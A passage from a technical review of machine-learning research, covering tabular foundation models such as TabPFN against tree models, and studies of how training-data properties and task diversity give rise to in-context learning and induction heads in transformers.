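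This looks like a crossover at around 100,000 rows. A prior learned from synthetic tables makes up for scarce data, and methods that fit their weights to the table itself catch up once the table is large enough. Where the crossover falls depends on the quality of the prior, just as it depended on the training recipe for images. For TabPFN-3.5, released in September 2026, the developers adjusted the generator of synthetic tables to produce more with unseen groups, many columns and columns of many categories, which were weak points of the earlier models. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on a reduced version of the same benchmark, but tuned ensembles of MLPs still led on tables with more than 100,000 rows, on unseen groups and on predicting later rows from earlier ones. On smaller tables, the model matched the best conventional methods on unseen groups and on predicting later rows.

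Pre-trained models do less well on medical data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost beat TabPFN-3 on two sets of intensive-care records, scoring 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU. TabPFN-3 was ahead or within 0.002 on the other six datasets. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) reports a tie between the two approaches. It probably makes sense to start with a pre-trained model for a few thousand rows, but tree models are still worth trying on a large hospital database.

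### Pre-trained forecasters

Forecasting models can learn a prior from other data in the same way. Salesforce's MOIRAI, for instance, trains on billions of observations from many fields and then forecasts a new series without further training. Its size gave it no clear advantage on the standard datasets, where Ilbert and colleagues' much smaller SAMformer matched it.

A forecast can also be set up as a table, with one row for each past moment and columns such as the hour and the day of the week. On fev-bench, a recent forecasting benchmark, the general version of TabPFN-3.5 beat TabPFN-TS-3, an earlier TabPFN model built for time series, even though the general version had no extra training on time series. This suggests that the general prior now covers much of what the specialised training had added. A comparison between two TabPFN models doesn't show an advantage over linear models.

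The evidence is worse for forecasters that reuse a language model. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reports that Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known forecasters of this kind, and that the remaining networks were orders of magnitude smaller and forecast as well or better.

### Have general models replaced specialised ones?

Rezaee reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series and proteins, to see whether models that work through language can replace specialised architectures. The language-based models were competitive in a few settings, such as prediction from a handful of examples. Even there, Sebastian Bordt and colleagues found that some strong results on tables could not be distinguished from memorisation of the benchmark. Bahare Fatemi and colleagues described the same graphs to a language model in different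 words, and its accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 points, depending on the task. A network with the graph structure built in avoids this variation because it does not rely on a description in words.

Rezaee found no evidence of general replacement and concluded that specialisation is "relocated rather than eliminated". Researchers in several fields tried language alone, found it insufficient and put the structure back in another form. Protein researchers, for example, added tokens that describe the folded shape. Rezaee chose the papers alone, and a second rater agreed only moderately on which ones to include, so the number of papers on each side is weaker evidence than the individual experiments.

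The review treats TabPFN as a separate case because it contains no language model and gets most of its bias from pre-training. It has replaced specialised methods on many small tables, which no language model in the review did. But its developers' knowledge has also been relocated rather than removed, since they keep improving the model by putting more of what they know about real tables into the generator that produces its pre-training data.

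## 2022: which properties of the training data produce in-context learning

TabPFN's developers trained it to learn from the examples in its input, but the first large language models could do this without being trained for it. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which had only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Earlier networks could do this only after special training, in which researchers changed the labels from one sequence to the next so that the network had to get them from its input.

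In-context learning appeared just as transformers were replacing recurrent networks, so the architecture was an obvious explanation, but the training text was another. Chan, Santoro and colleagues tested both in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). They started from three ways language differs from a standard training set. Words are bursty, or clustered, so "zither" may occur ten times in one article and not at all in the next thousand. A few words are very common and a great many are rare. Meanings also depend on context, so "bank" can be a business or the side of a river.

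### The Omniglot experiments

Chan and colleagues needed data in which they could change each of these properties separately, so instead of text they used images from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label (an arbitrary number), and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the network had to predict. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training.

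In a bursty sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the eight images. Another character also appeared three times, so that naming the most common label would not work. In the remaining sequences, the characters were chosen at random. A network can solve a bursty sequence by copying the label from the context or by recalling it from its weights. Both methods always give the same answer, so training could lead to either.

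Chan and colleagues tested the network separately for in-context and in-weights learning. The in-context test showed the network four examples each of two characters it had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random in every sequence. They compared only the network's scores for 0 and 1, so chance accuracy was 1/2. The in-weights test used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the context. The network had to choose among all the labels, so chance accuracy was usually 1/1,600. The main network was a 12-layer transformer trained for 500,000 steps.

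### Bursts, rare classes and variation

Raising the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. When the share was low, some networks began to learn in context but lost the ability later in training.

Chan and colleagues then kept 90% of the sequences bursty and varied the number of characters. Increasing it from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and again weakened in-weights learning. Each character appears less often when there are more of them, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the network trained on 1,600 characters memorised labels much more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each one. Rotating and flipping the images to produce 12,800 classes improved in-context learning further. Part of that gain may have come from characters that look the same after a flip, since the same image could then have two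 labels.

Giving characters several labels also helped. Each character's label varied randomly between sequences but stayed the same within a sequence, as a word usually keeps one meaning within a document. If a character has five equally likely labels, a model that has memorized all five will guess the right one only a fifth of the time, but it can still copy the label from the context.

Chan and colleagues were surprised to find that in-context learning generally became stronger as variation within a class increased. In the easiest condition, each character was always the same image. In harder ones they added random noise to the pixels, and in the hardest they used all 20 drawings of each character. Variation made both memorising and copying harder, but it hurt memorising more.

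Chan and colleagues concluded that in-context learning needs training data with both bursts and many rare classes. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) summarises the later evidence more cautiously, reporting that without such properties in the data, the ability appears after much more training or not at all.

### Skewed frequencies and both kinds of learning

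Large language models know facts and also learn from their prompts, but in the experiments so far each gain in one kind of learning cost some of the other. Every character had been equally common. Chan and colleagues now made the frequencies follow a power law, also called a Zipfian distribution, in which the class of rank $x$ has probability

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets the skew. With 12,800 classes, the ten most common make up less than 0.1% of draws when $\alpha = 0$, about 29% when $\alpha = 1$ and about 94% when $\alpha = 2$.

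With no skew, the transformer learned in context and memorised almost nothing. With strong skew, it memorised the common classes and lost in-context learning. At an exponent of 1 it did both well, and 1 is also roughly the exponent for words in natural languages. Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and warn that the best value may depend on the training setup. The transformer memorised only the ten most common classes and was at chance on the rest at every exponent. When it could answer with any label it knew, and not just 0 or 1, the transformer trained at an exponent of 1 gave labels from the context less often, and its score dropped.

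A skewed distribution also has a drawback. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that data with many extreme cases help a model identify the right task when conditions change but make it generalise worse, especially when data are scarce. Their experiments used simulated random processes, not text.

### Recurrent networks on the same data

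To test whether the architecture mattered, Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with an LSTM or a simpler recurrent network and kept everything else the same, with 1,600 classes and 90% bursty sequences. They trained all three architectures with 2 and 12 layers, using 15 combinations of training settings at each depth, for 90 runs in all. No recurrent network did better than chance at in-context learning. The transformers also memorised as well as the recurrent networks or slightly better, so the recurrent networks had not simply learned to memorise instead.

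The networks were only roughly matched in size, with about 628,000 weights in the 12-layer LSTM and 831,000 in the transformer. That gap is too small to explain why the recurrent networks failed completely, especially since they were also tried at many other settings. The result fits Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues' later proof about recurrent networks, since the ones tested here had to remember all eight images and labels until the query arrived. The failure may not extend beyond these networks, because researchers have since obtained in-context learning without attention.

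Both the architecture and the training data therefore mattered. A transformer trained on the wrong data did not learn in context, and neither did a recurrent network trained on the right data.

### Induction heads

A transformer can copy a label from its context with an induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes as a pair of attention heads in different layers. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the first head copies into each token some information about the token before it, so "sat" carries a record of "cat". At the second "cat", the other head attends to "sat" because of that record and makes "sat" more likely as the next word. This works for a name the model has never seen, because it depends on a match within the text and not on a stored fact. In the models studied, it needs at least two layers.

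On the Omniglot task, the model's representation of each label also encodes the image before it. The model copies the label whose encoded image is most similar to the query image.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage, which is how much the model gains from reading more. In models with more than one layer, most of this gain appeared abruptly, around 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. A change to the architecture that shifted the formation of the heads also shifted the gain. Removing heads gave causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only networks, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

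### Why the ability appears suddenly

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced the effects of Chan and colleagues' manipulations in a much smaller network, with two single-head attention layers followed by a small MLP. Reddy replaced the images with random vectors, eight to a sequence, and used 32 possible labels.

Accuracy on new classes rose slowly, then jumped when the two attention steps of the induction head formed together. During the slow phase, the network learned only to pick one of the labels in its context at random, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8 if all eight labels differ.

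A simplified version of Reddy's model shows why they depend on each other. Let $\beta$ be the strength with which each label attends to the item just before it, and $\gamma$ the strength with which the query looks for a label carrying a matching record. With $N$ pairs in the context, the share of the query's attention that goes to the correct label is

$$\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y} + 2N}, \qquad y = \gamma\,\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + N}$$

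With $N = 8$ and $\gamma = 9$, an untrained first step ($\beta = 0$) gives $y = 1$, and the correct label gets about 15% of the attention. A fully trained first step brings $y$ close to 9, and the label gets 99.8%. If $\gamma = 0$ instead, the label gets 1/17 however good the first step is. Each step helps little without the other, so gradient descent has only a weak signal until both have started to form.

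The MLP also has to connect each label it receives with the right answer, which it learns to do during the slow phase. Reddy removed that phase by using only eight labels and putting all of them in every sequence, so picking a label at random from the sequence no longer helped. Only two of six runs then learned the task in context.

On this account, the properties of the data determine whether the network first memorises the classes or forms an induction head. More classes and more variation slow memorisation, while bursts speed up the formation of the induction head. Whichever strategy first brings the training loss close to zero leaves the other with almost no error to learn from. With skewed frequencies, the network memorises the common classes quickly, but the rare ones keep the loss up until an induction head forms. This explains why memorisation and in-context learning can coexist and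 why the network never memorises the rare classes.

### In-context learning can fade

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained the same kind of network for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as Chan and colleagues had. They made every training sequence bursty, so that copying alone could solve the task. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then disappeared, while in-weights learning slowly improved. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal the disappearance.

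In-context learning still faded in deeper networks. More classes made the decline gentler, while more drawings per class raised the peak but made the decline steeper. An exponent of 1 for the class frequencies delayed both the peak and the decline, and an exponent of 2 prevented in-context learning from appearing. It faded faster when the researchers replaced the images with word representations from LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, although that dataset was also smaller.

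A moderate $\ell_2$ penalty on large weights stopped the decline in in-context learning for as long as training ran. This suggests that copying needs smaller weights than memorising 1,600 characters does. But the penalty left the network with little or no in-weights learning, so stopping training at the right moment was the only way found to keep both kinds of learning.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, investigated why in-context learning disappears, using a two-layer network of attention heads that saw two image-label pairs and a query. After the network stopped learning in context, it used a hybrid strategy of choosing, from the labels in the context, the one that training had linked to the query image. It did not rely on memory alone, since it did little better than chance when neither the query's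 character nor its label was in the context.

Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and character Y always had 25. A test sequence pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then ends with X as the query. Copying from the sequence gives 25, and the hybrid gives 24. The networks mostly copied early in training and later gave the trained label.

The hybrid uses only the second-layer half of the induction head, which still finds a label and copies it. Replacing the second layer with its final version hardly changed the network's behaviour at any point after the first abrupt improvement. The first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, so a label's representation no longer contained information about the image before it.

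This overlap also explains why in-context learning appears at all, even though the network eventually loses it with more training. On data that only copying could solve, the network got stuck for a long time. When the researchers gave it the second layer from a network that had already learned the hybrid, it quickly learned to copy. But in-context learning never appeared if the hybrid had fully formed first.

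Copying eventually loses to the hybrid because it has to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, while the hybrid matches it to a label that never changes. Singh and Moskovitz's team tested this by putting the exact query image in the context. In-context learning then persisted, and it showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network either. This is compatible with the earlier finding that variation within a class helps, because the training data still had 20 drawings of each character, which made memorising hard. Only the copy in the context was identical to the query, and that made matching easy.

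Other experiments suggest that the outcome depends on which strategy fits the training data better. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that a solution which was slower to learn but fitted the training data better gradually displaced one that worked on new data. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) considers a simple case with two possible labels, each wrong with probability $p$. A memorised rule is wrong with probability $p$. Copying the label of a single relevant example is wrong with probability $2p(1-p)$, because it fails when exactly one of the example and the query has the wrong label. If 10% of labels are wrong, the error rates are 10% for the memorised rule and 18% for copying, so training will favour the memorised rule. A larger number of relevant examples in the context would narrow the gap. In that paper's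 synthetic experiments, in-context learning had not completely disappeared after millions of steps, and Reddy's small network did not lose it either.

### Tests on natural text

Most of this evidence comes from handwritten characters and random vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that controlled changes to training data are rare at realistic scale because they are expensive. Smaller experiments on text support the importance of repetition.

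Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the share of passages in which at least one pair of neighbouring tokens occurred more than once. Induction heads became stronger as this share rose, and none formed when it was only 30%.

They then generated text from the statistics of real token pairs and trained 60 models on versions that differed in how often an earlier token came up again (frequency) and how often the same token followed it when it did (reliability). Induction heads formed at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, but not at a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10%, although both versions contain the same number of repeated pairs. The most important condition is that copying usually gives the right answer.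 In another experiment on artificial text, skewed token frequencies made a difference only when repetition was barely sufficient. Skew may therefore matter less for forming induction heads than the Omniglot results suggest, though this experiment did not test whether skew lets both kinds of learning coexist.

The point at which the heads form doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of text. It depends on the number of sequences per update, $B$, and their length in tokens, $C$, and hardly at all on the size of the model:

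$$\text{tokens seen} \approx 570{,}000 \times B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 and about 400 million for batches of 512. It fitted models of up to 7 billion weights. Longer sequences meant fewer updates before the heads formed, whereas *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts slowed their formation. A longer passage of natural text contains more repeated pairs, which can outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the right one.

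Induction heads may not be enough for learning a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt, cited by Aoyama and colleagues, found that a different set of heads does this in language models. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, tested this kind of learning directly, on tasks such as changing a verb's tense and deciding whether two words are synonyms. They looked for pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". To find these pairs automatically, they trained a model for one step on the earlier phrase and checked whether it then predicted the later one better.

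Researchers took pairs of similar phrases in the training text, replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one, and continued training GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion weights on the result. Accuracy on the in-context tasks fell by 51%, compared with 2% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The drop remained when they left out exact repetitions, so looser similarity matters too. The models had already learned from normal text, so the experiment shows that damaging these patterns weakens in-context learning, but not that a new model would fail to acquire the ability without them.

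Fading has also appeared in models trained on natural language. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) tested during training whether BERT-style models, which learn by filling in hidden words, could infer a word's part of speech from its sentence. This ability fell to chance after fairly little training for words the models had never seen, and declined much more slowly for other words. Neither result shows that a large language model loses the ability to learn from its prompt, which Singh and Chan's team did not test.

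### Photographs and brain signals

Burstiness alone was not enough to produce in-context learning on more complicated images. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 from scratch on sequences of labelled photographs from CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and a collection of textures. With bursty sequences like those of Chan and colleagues, the model learned nothing in context on any of the three datasets, but it learned strongly on all of them when the context contained exact copies of the query. Including exact copies also produced in-context learning on recordings of brain activity (EEG).

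An exact copy makes the matching step trivial, so the network can learn the other half of the induction head first. On Omniglot, a single copy was enough. Bratulić and colleagues conclude that burstiness is not essential, but one copy is still a repetition, so their result tells us more about what kind of repetition matters than about whether repetition matters. Text naturally contains exact repetition because the same word is always the same token, whereas photographs of two dogs are never identical.

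Engineers can also build the mechanism into the architecture. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) hard-wired induction-type heads into transformer, recurrent and convolutional models with 340 million weights, and lowered their perplexity on natural text by up to 6.7%. This general-purpose structure helped in addition to the patterns in the data, although larger models might gain less because they form such heads early in training anyway.

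## 2022 to 2026: how many distinct tasks are needed before a model learns in context

Suppose a transformer trains on 128 million short sequences, each of which poses a small prediction task. If the sequences come from only 64 distinct tasks, each appearing two million times, the transformer memorises those tasks, but if they come from 32,768 tasks, each appearing about 3,900 times, it can learn a method that also works on tasks it has never seen.

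Chan and colleagues had found a related effect in 2022, when more character classes pushed their networks towards in-context learning. Every synthetic table used to train TabPFN had its own rule, which avoided the question of how many tasks are needed. Other researchers have measured the minimum number of tasks a model needs to learn in context.

### Thousands of tasks from one set of digits

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues wanted a plain transformer to acquire a general learning method with as little built-in structure as possible. Earlier systems had built-in symmetries, such as indifference to the order of the inputs, which greatly reduced the number of tasks they needed. A transformer without these symmetries needs many tasks, and few ready-made ones exist, so they made their own from MNIST, a collection of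 handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied every image by one random matrix and shuffled the ten labels, so a scrambled 3 might be labeled 8 in one task and 0 in another. The transformer read scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next image.

The control was an MLP that saw one image at a time and so could not learn from context. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its number of weights, as expected if it was memorizing the tasks. A transformer could exceed that limit once it was large enough and had at least 8,192 ($2^{13}$) training tasks, and it then also handled new tasks.

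With few training tasks, the transformer labelled even the first image of a sequence correctly and did not improve as it read more. With more tasks, it improved as it read, but only on tasks from its training set, so it was identifying which of those tasks the sequence came from. With many tasks, it improved on unseen ones too. After training only on digits, it learned to label Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes, as well as a transformer trained on clothes did.

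The table compares its accuracy after 99 examples with that of methods that have more built-in structure. All the pretrained methods trained on scrambled digits.

| Method | What it has built in | Digits | Clothes | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | the learning rule | 70.3% | 50.8% | 14.8% |
| MAML | the learning rule, from learned starting weights | 53.7% | 48.4% | 17.4% |
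| VSML | weights shared so that input order does not matter | 79.0% | 68.5% | 24.1% |
| LSTM | almost nothing | 25.4% | 28.1% | 12.1% |
| Transformer | almost nothing | 73.7% | 62.2% | 19.4% |

The transformer came within five or six points of VSML, so training on thousands of tasks largely made up for its lack of built-in symmetry. Every method did poorly on the photographs, where guessing gives 10%. The random matrices had destroyed the spatial layout of the training images, so the transformer could not have learned that neighbouring pixels are related. When Kirsch and colleagues added a convolutional prior by replacing the raw pixels with features from a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45% after 100 examples.

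The LSTM did poorly because it has little room to store what it learns from the context. Across several architectures, the size of this working memory predicted performance much better than the number of weights did.

More tasks also made training harder. The loss typically stayed almost flat, for about 35,000 steps in one run, and then dropped sharply. Adding tasks lengthened this plateau, and some models were still on it when training ended at 50,000 steps. Larger batches shortened the plateau. Using one fixed order of labels in part of each batch removed it, apparently because the network could memorise something easy first.

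### A finite pool of regression problems

Linear regression, unlike the digit tasks, has a known best answer to compare a transformer with. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues defined a task as a hidden list $w$ of eight numbers. Each sequence contained up to 16 pairs of an input $x$, also eight numbers, and an output $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The transformer had to predict each output from its input and the pairs before it. Before training, they drew a pool of $M$ lists from a Gaussian distribution, and every training sequence used one of them. Inputs and noise were always new, so only the tasks repeated.

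The best predictor for the training pool considers only the lists in it. It gives each list a weight according to how well it fits the pairs seen so far, and averages them:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{pool}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Bigr)$$

If the pool has two lists, with total squared errors of 1 and 3 on the context, their weights are in the ratio $e^{-2}$ to $e^{-6}$, and the list with the smaller error gets 98% of the weight. This predictor fails on a task outside the pool, because it can only mix the lists in the pool.

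The best predictor for any task from the Gaussian distribution is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the inputs in the context and $y$ is the list of their outputs. Ridge regression stores no tasks and does worse than the pool predictor on the training pool, so the pool predictor always has the lower training loss.

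With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the pool predictor and failed on new tasks. As the pool grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. With around 32,000 tasks it did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks, although memorising the pool would still have given a lower training loss.

To find the threshold, Raventós and colleagues kept each pool of tasks fixed and trained on more sequences from it. With pools of about 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, more sequences moved the transformer away from ridge regression and made it worse at learning new tasks in context. With 32,768 tasks or more, they moved it closer to ridge regression. The threshold was therefore between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. Doubling the batch size had nearly the same effect as doubling the number of training steps.

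The transformer still did better on new tasks than the pool predictor when each list in the predictor was blurred by the amount that gave the best results on those tasks. This suggests that the transformer was not simply remembering the pool imprecisely.

The threshold depends on the problem and the network. It was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks for tasks with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, respectively. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered it but made the predictions worse. A transformer with half the layers and half the width had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$, because a larger network has more room to memorise. However, Kirsch and colleagues had found that a network needs a certain size to learn the general method at all.

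### An exact theory for linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the learning curves for the same regression problem in a much simpler model, a single attention layer without the softmax. The model averages $y_i x_i$ over the context to get a rough estimate of the hidden list $w$, then multiplies the average by a learned matrix and uses the result to predict.

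Their theory relates four quantities as the dimension $d$ of the inputs grows:

- The context needs a number of examples proportional to $d$, because it has to determine $d$ unknown numbers.
- The number of distinct tasks $k$ also has to grow in proportion to $d$, so that the tasks cover every direction.
- The number of training sequences $n$ has to grow with $d^2$, because the learned matrix has about $d^2$ entries.

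For $d = 100$, this means contexts and task pools in the hundreds and around 10,000 sequences.

More sequences do not always help. In the limit of long contexts and unlimited tasks, with $\tau = n/d^2$ and noise variance $\rho$, the error on new tasks is

$$1 - \tau + \frac{\rho}{1-\tau} \ \text{ for } \tau < 1, \qquad \frac{\rho\,\tau}{\tau - 1} \ \text{ for } \tau > 1$$

With $d = 100$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the error is 0.20 after 9,000 sequences, 1.01 after 9,900, 0.11 after 11,000 and 0.02 after 20,000. Always answering zero would also give an error of 1.01. The error peaks when the number of sequences equals the number of weights, so that the model can only just fit its training data, including the noise. A penalty on large weights reduces the peak.

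To measure memorising, Lu and colleagues took the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. With long contexts, plenty of sequences and no noise, this gap is

$$1 - \frac{k}{d} \ \text{ for } k < d, \qquad 0 \ \text{ for } k > d$$

The transition is at $k = d$, when there are just enough training tasks to cover every direction. With 50 tasks in 100 dimensions, the model has learned nothing about half of the directions in which a new task can point. With shorter contexts, the gap remains past the transition and shrinks in proportion to $d/k$.

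A predictor that stores the tasks improves far more slowly, because halving the typical distance between a new task and the nearest stored one takes about $2^d$ times as many tasks in $d$ dimensions. That factor is 256 in 8 dimensions and about 4 billion in 32.

Some steps in the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations agree closely with the formulas. In experiments with softmax attention and MLP layers, the error again peaked at a number of sequences proportional to $d^2$, and the transition from memorising to general learning still occurred.

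The theory explains why Raventós and colleagues' threshold doubled when the dimension did, but not why it was so high. Their transformers needed about 2,000 tasks per dimension, while the linear model needs about one. The two thresholds are defined differently. A full transformer can also store a list of tasks and look one up, which the linear model can't, so it probably needs a much larger pool of tasks before it learns in context instead of memorising.

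### What it costs to memorise

Counting bits shows why a network might end up with a higher training loss than it could reach. Suppose a task consists of eight numbers, each with eight possible values. Each number takes 3 bits to write down, so a task takes 24, and there are $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, possible tasks. A learner can store all $M$ tasks in its pool, which takes $24M$ bits. Or it can store a general method for working out the task from the context, which takes, say, 1,000 bits whatever the size of the pool.

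Storing the pool makes each sequence easier to predict. If the context is long enough to identify the task, the general method has to extract 24 bits from it, but a learner that knows the pool only has to extract $\log_2 M$ bits, which is $24 - \log_2 M$ fewer per sequence. Memorising is better once the total reduction across sequences exceeds the extra storage.

| Tasks in the pool | Bits to store the pool | Bits to store the general method | Bits saved per sequence | Sequences before memorising pays |
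|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,536 | 1,000 | 18 | 30 |
| 1,024 | 24,576 | 1,000 | 14 | 1,684 |
| 32,768 | 786,432 | 1,000 | 9 | 87,270 |
| 1,048,576 | 25,165,824 | 1,000 | 4 | 6.3 million |

The break-even point for memorising rises faster than the number of tasks because memorising more tasks takes more storage while its advantage shrinks. If the pool contains every possible task, memorising has no advantage.

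Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this trade-off into a quantitative model of training. They trained transformers on linear regression, on a classification task, and on predicting the colours of balls drawn from one of $M$ urns. In each case the network's behaviour was close to a memorising predictor, a generalising one or a mixture of the two. After $N$ training steps, the model gives the odds of memorising as

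$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorise})}{P(\text{generalise})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising solution's loss is on training tasks, and $\Delta C$ is how much more complex that solution is. The complexity of each solution is estimated as the compressed size of the code and data it needs. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, and a third inside $\Delta C$, are fitted to the network's outputs.

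Early in training $N$ is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. If the pool is small or medium-sized, the loss term eventually overtakes the complexity term and the network starts to memorise. Singh, Chan and colleagues had observed this fading of in-context learning. Because the evidence grows more slowly than $N$, the training time before memorisation starts rises even faster than in the table. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, the 52-fold rise in the break-even point between 1,024 and 32,768 tasks would mean a 2,700-fold rise in training time.

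With three constants fitted to some of the data from 11 training runs, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions, including under conditions left out of the fit. It also predicted that the time until generalisation fades grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, as the experiments confirmed. Widening the MLP layers made the networks memorise more, which the formula represents as a smaller penalty on complexity.

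The match is impressive, but all three settings have only two serious candidate solutions. Wurgaft and colleagues also assume that a solution's compressed length is linked to how difficult it is for a transformer, and they call this assumption a crucial limitation. The simple count in the table has the right direction but is far off in size. Raventós and colleagues' transformers saw 128 million sequences from 32,768 tasks, about 1,500 times the break-even number, without memorising them.

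The two teams disagree about large task pools. Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, more training only brings a transformer closer to ridge regression, and the threshold did not move when they extended their smaller network's training to 2 million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues saw models drift slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. A slow enough drift would be easy to miss in a run of ordinary length.

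### A race and a capacity limit

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) presents evidence for two thresholds, which may explain part of the disagreement. Each task was a Markov chain, defined by the probabilities of moving from any of ten states to any other. A two-layer transformer read a sequence generated by one of $K$ chains and predicted the next state.

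All the networks began by counting how often each state occurred. When $K$, the number of chains, was below about 94, they then learned to recognise which chain had produced the sequence and recall its table. When $K$ was higher, an induction head suddenly formed, and the network could also predict new chains.

The threshold of 94 chains results from a race like the one Reddy described in 2024, here between forming an induction head and memorising the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer when there are more. Gibson and colleagues tested this by slowing the formation of the induction head, which roughly doubled the threshold. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was reading, the threshold rose tenfold. At 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either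 formed the head early or never formed it.

Networks trained on between 94 and about 7,000 chains generalised for a while and then began to memorise. The time before memorisation began grew as $(7{,}000 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains, so going from 3,500 to 5,250 chains quadruples it. Above 7,000, the network should generalise indefinitely. That threshold is extrapolated from the curve, since no network can be trained forever. A separate estimate, from the share of chains memorised, gave about 5,000.

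This upper threshold seems to be a limit on capacity. The memorising circuit encodes each pair of neighbouring states, averages the codes over the sequence into one vector, and passes it to an MLP that makes the prediction. When the team swapped this vector between two sequences, the network predicted according to the wrong chain. In a simplified version of the circuit, the threshold grew roughly exponentially with the size of the vector, and removing one layer from the final MLP cut the threshold tenfold. With enough chains and a large enough vector, even this circuit could generalise, so a transformer doesn't strictly need an induction head to learn a new chain.

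### Variety as well as number

Even a million training tasks can cover only a small part of the possible ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, drew regression tasks from a cap around one pole of a sphere in ten dimensions, varying the cap's half-angle from 15 degrees to 180 (the whole sphere). With half-angles up to about 120 degrees, the transformers did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, they did about equally well everywhere. When the outputs were noisy, the change came at about 135 degrees.

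In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface is close to its equator, so a 120-degree cap covers about 94% of it and a 135-degree cap about 99%. The result is therefore less impressive than the angles make it seem. It still goes beyond what the best predictor for the training tasks could do, because that predictor never gives an answer outside the cap. Some generalisation beyond the cap also began at 45 degrees, where the cap covers less than 1% of the sphere.

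With few examples in the context, the specialised transformers, trained on narrow caps, beat ordinary least squares on tasks from their cap. The one trained on the narrowest cap fell behind when the context was long. This is the familiar crossover between a strong prior and a weak one. Here the strong prior came from training, and the context length corresponds to the amount of data.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048 along with the angle, training 480 models in all. Some models memorised, some generalised only inside the cap, and some generalised everywhere. The outcome depended on both the angle and the number of tasks, so the number alone does not predict it.

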